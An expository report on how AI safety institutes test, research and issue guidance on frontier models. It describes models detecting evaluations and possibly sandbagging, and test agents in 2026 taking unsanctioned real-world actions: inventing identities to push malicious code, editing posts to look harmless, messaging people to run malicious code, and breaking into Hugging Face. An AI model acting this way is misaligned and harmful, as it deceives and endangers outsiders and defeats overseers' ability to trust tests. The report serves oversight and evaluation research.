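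Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is or may be under test. A simulated office may contain clues that a capable model can notice, such as tools that return implausible data or files that contradict one another. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment with an open-source agent, OpenClaw, which it put in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) on its research platform. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

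AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. For Mythos Preview, the April model, the website Failure First cites a figure of about 29% from Anthropic's documentation. That figure covers awareness the model did not put into words, so the two figures don't show a rise. OpenAI has also said that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

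A model's awareness that it is being tested matters more for some tests than for others. A model that notices a hacking test and passes it has still shown that it can hack. Awareness undermines a capability test only if the model deliberately does worse than it could, which researchers call *sandbagging*. A behaviour test measures what a model chooses to do, and that choice may depend on whether it thinks the situation is real. Similarly, a driving examiner can see whether a learner is able to park, but not whether the learner will speed when alone.

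| If the model noticed the test | What the result is worth |
|---|---|
| It succeeded at a dangerous task | Still proves the ability |
| It failed at a dangerous task | May be a real limit, or deliberate underperformance |
| It behaved badly | Still a serious warning |
| It behaved well | May hold only while it suspects a test |

Suppose a model behaves well in all 100 of its behaviour tests. The formula used earlier for repeated attempts would put its true rate of bad behaviour below 3%, with 95% confidence. Now suppose the model identified 96 of them as likely tests, and that this was enough to make it behave well. Only the other four show how often it behaves badly otherwise, and with four good results that rate could be as high as 53% at the same confidence level.

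That is the worst case. The 96% measures how often the model considered that it might be in a test, and it may have acted no differently. A model might also suspect a test during much of its real work, and then how it behaves when it suspects one would be a fairly good guide to how it behaves in use. Evaluators would need to know how much the model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test, which is much harder to measure than how often it mentions one.

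Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse, if it decides that nobody real can get hurt. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) re-created the July 2026 test in which an agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its human targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar but less pronounced behaviour.

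Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model reasoned that the situation was simulated. This seems right, because an agent working in a real company could wrongly conclude that its situation was simulated, and its actions would do the same damage.

Good behaviour in tests is hard to interpret. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested in this kind of scenario. Newer models behaved better, but the two organisations disagree about whether training had improved them or they had noticed they were being evaluated. More tests of the same kind won't settle the disagreement. Not every newer model improved. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this type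 in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

Developers have drawn strong conclusions from behaviour tests. In April, Anthropic argued that its assessment of Mythos Preview would probably have detected coherent misalignment, which roughly means consistently pursuing aims the developer did not intend. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, discusses that argument on its blog. The argument is harder to make for a model that almost always considers that it might be in a test.

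One remedy is to make tests more realistic, with believable data and tools that respond as they would in actual use. According to AIAIAI.FYI, OpenAI also monitors models during training and internal use, and has AI agents search for misbehaviour. Monitoring models while they do real work avoids part of the problem, because the tasks are not staged. AISI ran a contest to evaluate ten methods of detecting sandbagging and published the results in December 2025.

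### Tests can do harm

In late July 2026, AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using 122 runs of seven models across both. On the morning of 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. Staff found that an agent had proposed a malicious code change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the agents had been acting against outsiders since 25 July. AISI's *Incident Report* gives the full count.

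| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

The Mythos 5 agent that invented identities to win over the project's maintainers took most of the 19 actions, as part of one sustained effort. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also sent people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. In several cases, only an alert human, such as the maintainer who refused the change, prevented real harm, which AISI said was narrowly avoided.

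The rate of nine runs in 43 may overstate how readily Mythos 5 starts such an attack by itself. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The five models that made no such attack averaged only about nine runs each, too few to show that they are safer.

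AISI had given all the agents internet access so that they could download the tools a human attacker would have, so none of them had to break out of its sandbox. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that the task could not be solved within the rules, but agents in other runs went outside the task's limits even with correct instructions.

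AISI had some warning from its cheating study, which came out only four days before the agents' first unsanctioned action. The study described an agent that used an outside service to attack AISI's systems after receiving an impossible task. AISI had responded by securing those systems further, but it left internet access open on the cyber ranges, although its other evaluations already had detailed network controls. AISI admits that it had accepted this risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

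Other evaluators made similar mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests, all built by the same outside partner, in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Claude's behaviour was more excusable than that of the agents in AISI's test, because its false belief came from the testers. One of the incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August.

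AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and promised three changes before resuming them. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that it had made all three:

- Staff now have to justify internet access for a test, and the ranges have tighter controls on what agents can reach.
- Monitoring follows each evaluation as it runs and can flag or block an action that is out of bounds.
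- The institute has revised how it designs tests and their environments. Its August plan included checking that each task can be solved by the intended route.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped with the work, which AISI described as a first phase. AISI said that more security work remained, and at that point it had resumed most but not all of its testing. AISI (2026) later stated the aim more strictly, saying that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

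Because of the incident, AISI also lost testing time and some of its access to models. The pause lasted about two months, while OpenAI was preparing Astra. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models after incidents it had disclosed itself. In September, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) relayed reports that AISI would not get either company's new models, the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined. Anthropic has since resumed outside cyber testing with several layers of controls, including checks that a sandbox is isolated and systems that can end a test before an unauthorised action goes through (Captain Compliance, *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*). AISI's results for the pre-release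 Mythos 5.2 show that it was again getting at least some of Anthropic's models early.

Stricter containment makes tests less realistic. An agent that can't download ordinary hacking tools may score lower than it would if an attacker were using it, and a blocked connection is another clue that it is being tested. With its tighter controls, AISI is trying to allow only the connections a test needs. That still requires predicting which connections those are, and the July agents did things that AISI had not predicted.

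### What a short test before release misses

Some behaviour appears only after a model has worked for a long time. Before using Mythos Preview more widely as an agent inside the company, Anthropic ran a new 24-hour review of the model's behaviour. The most concerning behaviour emerged later, during monitored internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Anthropic had been most worried about long runs by agents connected to networks, which are hard to test in a short period.

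An institute normally has more than a day to test a model before release, but it can't replace a long test with many short ones. Running thirty copies of a model for one day won't show what a single agent does after a month of work. Compute also limits testing. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes AISI's conclusion that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

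Testing can also miss rare behaviour because it covers too few cases. Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, a rate of about one in 47,000. At that rate, an institute that ran 1,000 tests would have about a 2% chance of seeing at least one such incident. The rate would certainly vary between set-ups, as AISI's ten runs in 122 show. But a model with millions of users will be used in far more situations than any test can include.

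Test results can also go out of date. The developer may keep training the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview during AISI's tests, or later give it new tools and more computing power. Even if the model stays the same, attackers improve. In February 2026 AISI published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so a safeguard that passed a test in January might have failed it in March.

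Anyone can change an open-weight model. In October AISI reported on open models that work with proteins, whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. This worked well as a safeguard, but users could undo it with further training. A test of the original model doesn't cover altered copies, and nobody knows how many exist.

The obvious remedy for a closed model is to test it again. The US centre's agreements allow testing after release, and the UK institute kept trying to break OpenAI's safeguards through two launches in 2025. Retesting works as long as the developer reports significant changes and continues to give access.

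### Use inside the company

Developers run their models internally for weeks or months before releasing them, and may never release some. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during one of the company's cybersecurity evaluations. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research prototype with reduced refusals for cyber tasks. OpenAI had also left out the classifiers that block dangerous cyber activity in its products, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability, as Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains.

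A test tied to public release would have missed the prototype, which was not a product, and would not have dealt with the main problem with GPT-5.6 either. The US government had reviewed that model before its broad launch, and a good review could have shown how well it hacks. But the break-in also depended on how OpenAI ran its own test, including what the agents could reach and who was watching, and an institute that receives a copy of a model doesn't examine those arrangements. OpenAI admitted nobody was monitoring the model that escaped, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

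OpenAI then paused two weeks of training meant to prepare models for deployment and put its largest planned run of that type on hold, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports. Its most capable training runs must now use new monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to computing costs. The company also began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour "throughout all of training", according to a statement quoted in the newsletter thezvi. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* quotes OpenAI's reasoning that, as models improve, "the risks associated with developing and testing them internally also grow".

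These measures move the checks to an earlier stage, but OpenAI runs them itself. The UK institute, AISI, has started to examine that stage from outside, and in July it published early lessons from attacking the internal monitors that frontier companies use to watch their own models. Testing these monitors addresses the gap exposed by the Hugging Face break-in more directly than another pre-launch test would, because the monitors are supposed to stop an agent while it works inside the company. Like most of the institute's work, this testing depends on the companies' consent.

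### What better engineering could fix

Engineering could remove most of the causes of AISI's July incident. Software can check that a task is solvable, restrict an agent's connections and stop a run when the agent leaves its assigned target. Bigger budgets would help with tests that end too early. AISI made its main changes in about two months, which suggests that money and staff time were larger obstacles than gaps in scientific knowledge. It has since published its views on how developers should handle the same problems.

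Cheating and evaluation awareness are harder to prevent. Better monitors and more realistic simulations will help, but models are also getting better at finding shortcuts and recognising simulations. It is unclear whether evaluators can keep up, and judging by the 96% figure, they currently seem to be behind on evaluation awareness.

The other limits come from testing a nearly finished model for a few weeks. Even with a well-designed test, an institute can't observe a month of work in two weeks, examine changes the developer has not yet made or prevent an accident that happened before the model arrived. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that pre-deployment testing is still necessary but should no longer be the main means of control. It proposes relying more on releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use, handling incidents and renewing permission periodically.

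The developer of a closed model can watch how people use it after release, and can change or withdraw it if something goes wrong. For an open-weight model, a test before release is the last chance to find a danger while the developer can still withhold the weights.

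## What research the institutes do

*Foundational research* addresses questions whose answers would improve both the testing of many models and the advice institutes give to developers. One such question is how to tell whether a model behaves well only when it detects signs of a test, for which nobody yet has a reliable method. Working out how many attempts a hacking test needs is also foundational research, but running that test on GPT-6.2 Astra is not.

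*The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists "foundational technical research" among the institutes' jobs. It divides the science of AI safety into two kinds of work. The first is technical and tries to explain why models behave as they do and to make them reliable. The second concerns how people build, use and monitor models.

Research overlaps with testing. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues) points out that elicitation, or getting the best performance out of a model, can take repeated adjustments to that model. Someone inventing a new elicitation method may therefore need as much access as someone running a test.

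### How to evaluate a model

Every evaluation needs software that gives problems to the model, collects its answers and marks them. If each laboratory writes its own, the results are hard to compare. In April 2024 the AI Security Institute released its evaluation software, Inspect, for anyone to use and change.

An evaluation in Inspect is called a *task*, and it combines a set of problems with a solver and a scorer. The problems might be 100 chemistry questions, each stored with its correct answer. The *solver* is the procedure for getting an answer from the model. A simple solver only sends the question, while a more elaborate one gives the model tools and lets it work for hours. The *scorer* compares the result with the stored answer, either by exact match or by using another model.

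Because these parts are separate, a researcher can change one without changing the others. If a model's score rises from 40% to 55% when the only change is a solver with better tools, the earlier set-up understated what the model could do.

Organisations outside government also use Inspect. METR, for example, moved its evaluations to Inspect from its own software. In November 2024 AISI added Inspect Evals, a collection of dozens of ready-made evaluations, and offered a bounty for new ones. A bug in shared software can distort many laboratories' results, though public code gives more people a chance to find it.

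AISI also studies how to interpret test scores. Testers usually run each problem several times, and counting every attempt as separate evidence can make a score seem more precise than it is. In 2024 the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet had ten attempts at each of 40 American hacking challenges and succeeded in 26.5% of the attempts. If all 400 attempts were independent, the standard error would be about 2.2 percentage points. But on most challenges the model succeeded either every time or never, so repeating a challenge added little information. Treating the 40 challenges as the evidence gives a standard error of roughly 6.5 points. With an error that large, a rival model's ten-point lead could well be luck, even though it would look decisive with the smaller error.

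In 2025 AISI researchers released HiBayES, a statistical package for analysing results from AI model tests. It groups attempts by problem and problems by subject, then estimates how much of the variation in results comes from each level. When there is little data on one problem, it also draws on results for similar ones.

Inspect stores transcripts from different evaluations in one format, so a program that looks for cheating or broken tools in one test's transcripts can also search those from older tests. AISI used AI to help search transcripts this way in its July 2026 study of cheating.

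### New tests of dangerous abilities

DualChem, the chemistry benchmark, came out of a research agreement that Scale AI and the US centre signed in February 2025. FedScoop reports that the government chose chemistry when Scale asked which area of national security to start with. Government specialists helped decide what the benchmark should cover, and chemists, most with advanced degrees, wrote the questions.

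*Dual-use* knowledge has both peaceful and harmful applications. Existing safety benchmarks often contain openly harmful requests, but real questions are rarely so clear. DualChem's 600 questions resemble what a working chemist might ask about designing a molecule, making it, purifying it or checking the result. Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, gave the example of synthesising a protein, where the same process could produce a good material or a bad one.

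*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that models answered about half of the questions correctly on average. Scale also tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, who scored about 32% without a model and 48% with one.

An uplift of 16 percentage points is large, but it was measured in people who already had chemistry training, so it is weak evidence about complete novices. If the questions were comparable, the graduates with a model's help also did slightly worse than the average model alone. They may have had a weaker model or rejected some of its good answers. If they rejected good answers, human judgement is currently limiting the uplift, and an agent working alone would not have that limit.

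Sehwag was most surprised that models often answered questions they had flagged as dual-use. Answering can be reasonable, since most people who ask how to purify a compound have ordinary reasons. But models should refuse more often when the risk is high and the benefit is low, and Sehwag's team did not find that pattern. The models' ratings of each risk's severity also agreed only weakly with experts' ratings. Simply training these models to refuse more would therefore probably block many legitimate requests from chemists along with the dangerous ones.

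Scale has kept the questions private. Max Fenkell, its head of policy, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they do well on familiar questions without being equally good at the subject. Secrecy guards against this, but it also prevents outside chemists from checking the questions for errors.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) used experiments to measure how persuasive AI models are, because persuasion depends on how people react, which a set of questions can't measure. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 different models, and the researchers measured how far the participants' opinions moved. The institute announced the publication of the experiments in the journal *Science* in December 2025.

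Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts made it up to 27% more persuasive. Both had more effect than making the model larger or tailoring its arguments to the individual. Models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

A modest open-weight model may not seem persuasive in pre-deployment tests, but a political campaign could later train it to persuade.

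### Making models safer

*Alignment* means making AI systems act reliably as people intend. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* invites outside researchers to work on either of two problems. The first is how to stop an AI system from doing something dangerous even if it tries, which researchers usually call *control*. The second is how to design systems that don't try to do dangerous things.

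One theoretical project at AISI studies *debate*, in which two AI models argue about a claim and a less capable judge, such as a person, decides who is right. Geoffrey Irving, later AISI's chief scientist, helped invent the method at OpenAI in 2018. It is meant to help people supervise systems whose work they can't check directly. Researchers hope that it is easier for an honest model to find a flaw in an argument than for a dishonest model to hide one.

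That hope can fail, for example when a model wrongly answers that an enormous number is prime. Its argument divides the possible factors into thousands of ranges, with a separate statement for each range that it contains no factor. At least one of these statements must be false, but the honest opponent can't work out which, and the judge sees a long argument in which nobody has found a mistake.

In 2025 Irving and two researchers at Google DeepMind published a version of debate designed to deal with this. One model, the prover, still breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely each smaller claim is to be true and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover can challenge any estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. A prover that can't locate the factor has no good way to choose which estimate to challenge.

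The researchers proved that an honest prover can win using about as much computation as its opponent if the argument is stable, meaning that tiny changes in the estimates don't change its conclusion. The proof covers an idealised game and doesn't show that real training would produce models that play it well, or that most useful arguments are stable. It gives experimenters a more promising design to try and a specific condition to check.

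### Paying outside researchers

AISI also funds this kind of work outside government. Its largest programme, the Alignment Project, opened on 30 July 2025 with over £15m, according to the AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). By February 2026 the total was over £27m, including £5.6m from OpenAI, the government announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Other partners include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the Canadian and Australian institutes, and several philanthropic funds.

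The AI Security Institute received more than 800 grant applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1m, and would average about £450,000 if the whole £27m went into them. Recipients can also get computing power and support from one of the institute's alignment researchers.

Other programmes make smaller grants. In April 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) announced 20 awards, each worth up to £200,000, for research on systemic safety, which concerns AI's effects on society and on the systems society depends on. AISI's Challenge Fund offers universities and non-profit organisations £50,000 to £200,000 per project, and asks them to propose research that would not happen without the money.

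Several companies are helping to pay for research into the failings of their own products. OpenAI said its contribution would not influence which projects received money, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. AISI oversees the selection, which makes the arrangement more independent than a company choosing its own grantees. AISI could still come to rely on company money and avoid subjects that might put the donors off, but there is no sign that this has happened.

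It is too early to judge the results, because the government announced the awards in February 2026 and most of the projects are probably still running. The number of applications is good evidence that many researchers want to work on alignment, but it doesn't show whether the grants will lead to better methods.

The programme's future is uncertain. In February the government promised a second round for the summer. By August, the AI Security Institute's page *The Alignment Project* described the fund as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute still expected to offer other academic grants.

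Between those two dates, several of AISI's alignment researchers announced that they were leaving to start a non-profit. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported in June that they had joined forces with Timaeus, a small group that works on alignment theory, because they thought that "alignment is not on track". The new organisation, first called Sequent and now Resolution, aims to find methods that would give people more confidence in the safety of superintelligent systems. *Resolution (fka Sequent)* lists Irving among the founders, along with Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from AISI's alignment team, and says that more of the team will join.

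Resolution wants 40 to 80 staff within two years and a large office in Berkeley. The research may well continue there, perhaps faster. But AISI has lost its chief scientist and part of the team that ran the Alignment Project. Those losses would make a second round of the project harder to organise, whether or not they are why AISI dropped it.

### What governments learn together

The international network announced in Seoul began with ten members: the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia. Their experts first met in San Francisco in November 2024. CSIS argued that sharing priorities and expertise could keep members from duplicating research, but warned that cooperation takes staff time and possibly money.

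The network's most concrete research has been its joint testing exercises, in which several institutes run similar tests and compare their results and methods.

| Date | What the institutes tested | What they learned about testing |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on academic knowledge, faithfulness to a supplied text, and use of several languages | Small differences in method can change the results |
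| June 2025 | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, on safeguards in ten languages | AI graders are not equally reliable in every language, so people need to check them |
| July 2025 | Agents, on leaking sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks | Settings affect agents' scores, and testers need to read the transcripts as well |

As an example of the 2024 result, two laboratories might give the same model the same multiple-choice questions, but one asks for a letter immediately and the other lets the model reason first. The second laboratory will often report a higher score. If each published only its own score, readers might think that one government had found the model more capable than the other had.

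The 2025 language exercise, led by Singapore, covered Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The testers translated prompts on subjects such as violent crime and privacy, and tried to jailbreak the models. Safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English. An English-speaking laboratory would struggle to run such a test alone, because translators and graders have to recognise when an answer is harmful in the local language and culture. A country that can't afford to test frontier models on the scale Britain does can still contribute its knowledge of local language and culture.

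In the July agent exercise, Singapore led the work on leaks and fraud, and the UK institute led the work on cyberattacks. The exercise focused more on testing methods than on ranking the models. For instance, when an agent never finished a fraudulent transaction, testers could tell only from the transcript whether it had recognised the fraud or just failed to operate the payment tool.

CSIS had urged the members to decide what their network was for. The network's present name refers to measurement, evaluation and science instead of safety, which suggests that its purpose is to agree on how to measure models. That is politically easier than agreeing on how safe a model has to be, and governments with very different policies can use the same measurements. The UK institute coordinates the network.

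AISI also coordinates the *International AI Safety Report*, a review chaired by Yoshua Bengio of what scientists know about advanced AI's abilities and risks. An interim version came out in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. The report collects existing research and explains where experts disagree, much as the UN's climate panel does for climate science. This is useful to governments that can't read thousands of papers themselves. AI changes quickly, though, so a review that takes months to write can miss the latest models.

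### In-house teams, grants and partnerships

Institutes can do research themselves, fund others to do it or work with a company. Thurnherr and colleagues compare these options for developing new evaluations, but most of their points apply to research in general.

| Way of working | Speed | Independence from developers | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | Can start at once if the right staff are there | High, apart from the need to keep developers' goodwill | Early access, and classified information if needed |
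| Grants to outside researchers | Months to choose projects, then months or years of work | Depends on who else funds the researchers | Usually public or open-weight models |
| Partnership with a testing company | Depends on negotiation and the partner's capacity | Depends on the partner's owners and customers | Public models are enough for many question sets |
| Joint research with a developer | Quick where the developer already has the model and tools | Lowest | Potentially the deepest |

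Neither grants nor partnerships have been especially quick. The AI Security Institute planned to sort the Alignment Project's first applications within a week of the deadline, give shortlisted applicants four weeks with a research sponsor, and decide by mid-November 2025, less than four months after the launch. The public announcement of the winners came almost seven months after the launch. DualChem appeared 20 months after Scale and the US centre signed their agreement. By contrast, the Zero Energy cyber range took five months to build. These projects are too different for a precise comparison, but a government facing an urgent risk would probably do better to use people it already employs.

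In-house researchers can also advise officials directly. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving describes meetings between experts in machine learning, law, policy and the civil service. At first, Irving spent about 80% of their technical advising time on *safety cases*, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe for a particular use. By the end, about 80% of it went on wider questions across most of AISI's research teams, work for which an academic with a two-year grant would not normally be available.

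Grants are better for risky ideas and for getting several independent groups to work on the same problem. Thurnherr and colleagues also note that grants give the institute less control over quality, and that it may not know exactly how an evaluation was made. AISI's research sponsors should reduce these problems, though a sponsor who helped write a proposal may find it harder to judge the project critically.

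Partnerships with companies raise more questions about independence. Scale worked with the US centre under a cooperative research and development agreement. Under American law, an agency can contribute staff and equipment to such an agreement but can't pay its partner. This suits a centre with such a small budget, but it means the partner needs its own reason to take part. Fenkell said that Scale could "easily" build similar tests in any area the government cares about, and DualChem helps advertise that ability. Meta, which develops its own AI models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. These interests are a reason for someone else to repeat DualChem's results, though they don't make the results wrong.

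Security clearances are less of an obstacle to such partnerships than they might seem. Thurnherr and colleagues say that much of the work on biological tests needs no secret information, because a test can measure how well a model helps with ordinary laboratory methods. DualChem takes a similar approach in chemistry. A government can reserve the few questions that reveal something about weapons for its own staff.

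Institutes get the best access by working directly with developers. In December 2025, AISI and Google DeepMind signed a research agreement that covers shared access to the company's models, data and ideas. One subject of the research is how to monitor a model's reasoning, which outsiders can't study properly if they see only a summary of that reasoning. Developers know their models best but also have the most to lose from a bad result, so Thurnherr and colleagues want public bodies to play a bigger role where the risks are most serious.

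Company support can exceed public funding. In October 2026 the British government announced £100m for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, separate from AISI. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200m in credits for their models, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Credits are useful for research, but a lab that depends on them will find it easier to study those two companies' models than other developers' models.

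AISI received an additional £120m in the same announcement for testing, research and technical standards. The government did not say how much of it is for research, and the money would be hard to divide when the same people often design a test and run it. AISI now has over 100 technical staff, compared with just over 30 researchers in May 2024. Even if AISI had paid for the whole Alignment Project, the project's £27m would equal only 7.5% of the £360m in funding reported for the institute in May 2026.

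## What guidance the institutes publish and who follows it

Institutes publish some of what they learn from research and testing as *guidance*, or advice on good practice. They write it mainly for developers, but also for people who evaluate or buy models. Guidance has no legal force, and institutes do not normally check who follows it.

Guidance is advice, such as a fire service's recommendation that people test their smoke alarms every month. A technical standard is more exact. A standard for smoke alarms specifies how loud an alarm must be and how to measure it, so that two laboratories testing the same alarm reach the same result. Experts usually agree on standards through a formal body such as the International Organization for Standardization, and companies can normally choose whether to follow them. A rule is compulsory, such as a law that makes landlords fit alarms.

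Most of what the institutes publish is guidance. Turning it into a standard would often require agreeing on numbers, such as how many hours a safeguard should withstand attack, and there is little evidence to base those numbers on.

### Inside AI 800-1

The US centre's main guidance for developers is AI 800-1, which covers the deliberate misuse of powerful models, including to make weapons, carry out cyberattacks and generate sexual images of children. The centre released the first draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), in July 2024. A dual-use foundation model is roughly a large general-purpose model that can do useful work but could also seriously threaten security or public health.

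The draft had 21 practices under seven objectives:

- anticipate how people might misuse the model;
- plan how to manage that risk;
- prevent theft of the model;
- measure the risk;
- release the model only when the risk is under control;
- watch for misuse after release and respond to it;
- tell the public about the risk and how the company manages it.

Each practice comes with recommendations and a list of records that could show whether the developer carried it out. The fifth objective, on the decision to release a model, shows how this works.

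Suppose a developer has a model that is good at finding software flaws, and fears that a criminal gang could use it to break into companies. By this stage the developer should have described that threat, decided how much risk it will accept and measured what the model can do.

| Practice | What the developer might do | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1: Assess how a release would affect the risk | Compare offering the model online, letting customers fine-tune it and publishing its weights | The access, risks and planned safeguards for each option |
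| 5.2: Choose safeguards that match the risk | Add a filter for hacking requests and have a red team attack it | A list of the safeguards and a summary of the test results |
| 5.3: Release only if the risk is adequately managed | Go ahead, change the plan, delay or cancel | The reasons for concluding that the risk was within the company's limit |

The options under practice 5.1 differ in how much control the developer keeps. NIST warns that letting customers fine-tune a model can make jailbreaks much harder to prevent, and that publishing the weights makes misuse harder to detect or respond to.

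NIST also suggests leaving a margin of safety, because attackers keep learning after a release. For example, if a developer wants a jailbreak to take a skilled attacker at least 100 hours, and its red team needed 110, the safeguard passes. But one tip on an internet forum could cut the time to less than 100 hours, so a cautious developer would strengthen the filter or release the model to fewer customers at first. These figures are illustrative, and NIST sets none of its own.

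The developer therefore has wide discretion, since it sets the limit, chooses the test and judges the result. Two companies could follow every practice and make opposite decisions about the same model. An outsider could see from their records where they disagreed, but only if the companies shared them.

### How the draft changed

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 had directed the Commerce Department to produce guidelines of this kind. NIST released the draft on 26 July 2024 and took comments until 9 September, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024). More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society responded, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. NIST published a revised draft on 15 January 2025 and took comments for another two months.

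The centre could also consult a consortium that the Commerce Department launched in February 2024. Its roughly 280 members included companies, universities, non-profit groups and leading AI developers. Developers know which advice is practical, but they also have an interest in keeping it undemanding. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the consortium influenced AI 800-1.

In its public comments, SIIA, a trade association for software companies, asked NIST to label a practice "aspirational" if there was no technical guidance on how to carry it out. NIST instead added a note that some objectives may be difficult to achieve fully with current science. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, reported that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) also welcomed changes that matched the advocacy group's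 earlier feedback. Others may have asked for the same changes, so it isn't clear whose comments led NIST to make them.

The revision, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), has 20 practices and much more practical detail. New appendices cover how to measure misuse risk and how to apply the guidelines to chemical and biological weapons and to cyberattacks. A new section describes what eight other groups, from cloud providers to members of the public, can do.

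NIST also put more emphasis on *marginal risk*, the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. This is a reasonable way to judge a single release, but each released model becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Ten small increases could therefore add up to a large one without any single assessment showing it.

In three places the advice became softer:

| Subject | July 2024 | January 2025 |
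|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | Set a threshold for each threat and record it | Match safeguards to the model's abilities, considering the company's tolerance for risk |
| Red teams | Rely on outside experts who are independent of the developer | Consider independence as one factor in choosing a team |
| Risk that is still too high before release | Modify, delay or cancel the release | Modify or delay the release |

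NIST still advised companies to adjust or halt development if they learned of an increased risk that someone would steal a model whose safety depends on secrecy. The change on thresholds probably matters most. If a company has written down its limit in advance, its own staff can point out when a model exceeds it. A company that only has to use "appropriate" safeguards can much more easily argue afterwards that it did.

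President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, five days after the revised draft came out. NIST kept the comment period open until 15 March. Almost 21 months later, it does not appear to have published a final version or withdrawn the draft. An update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) described the project as active in August 2025, but there has been little public sign of activity since. Developers can still use the draft, though they can't know which parts NIST would keep.

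### Newer guidance

The US centre's guidance since then has mostly been about evaluating models and securing AI agents. In January 2026 it released a draft, AI 800-2, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced. In an automated benchmark, software gives a model a fixed set of problems and scores its answers. The draft covers choosing a benchmark that suits the purpose, running it, and analysing and reporting the results.

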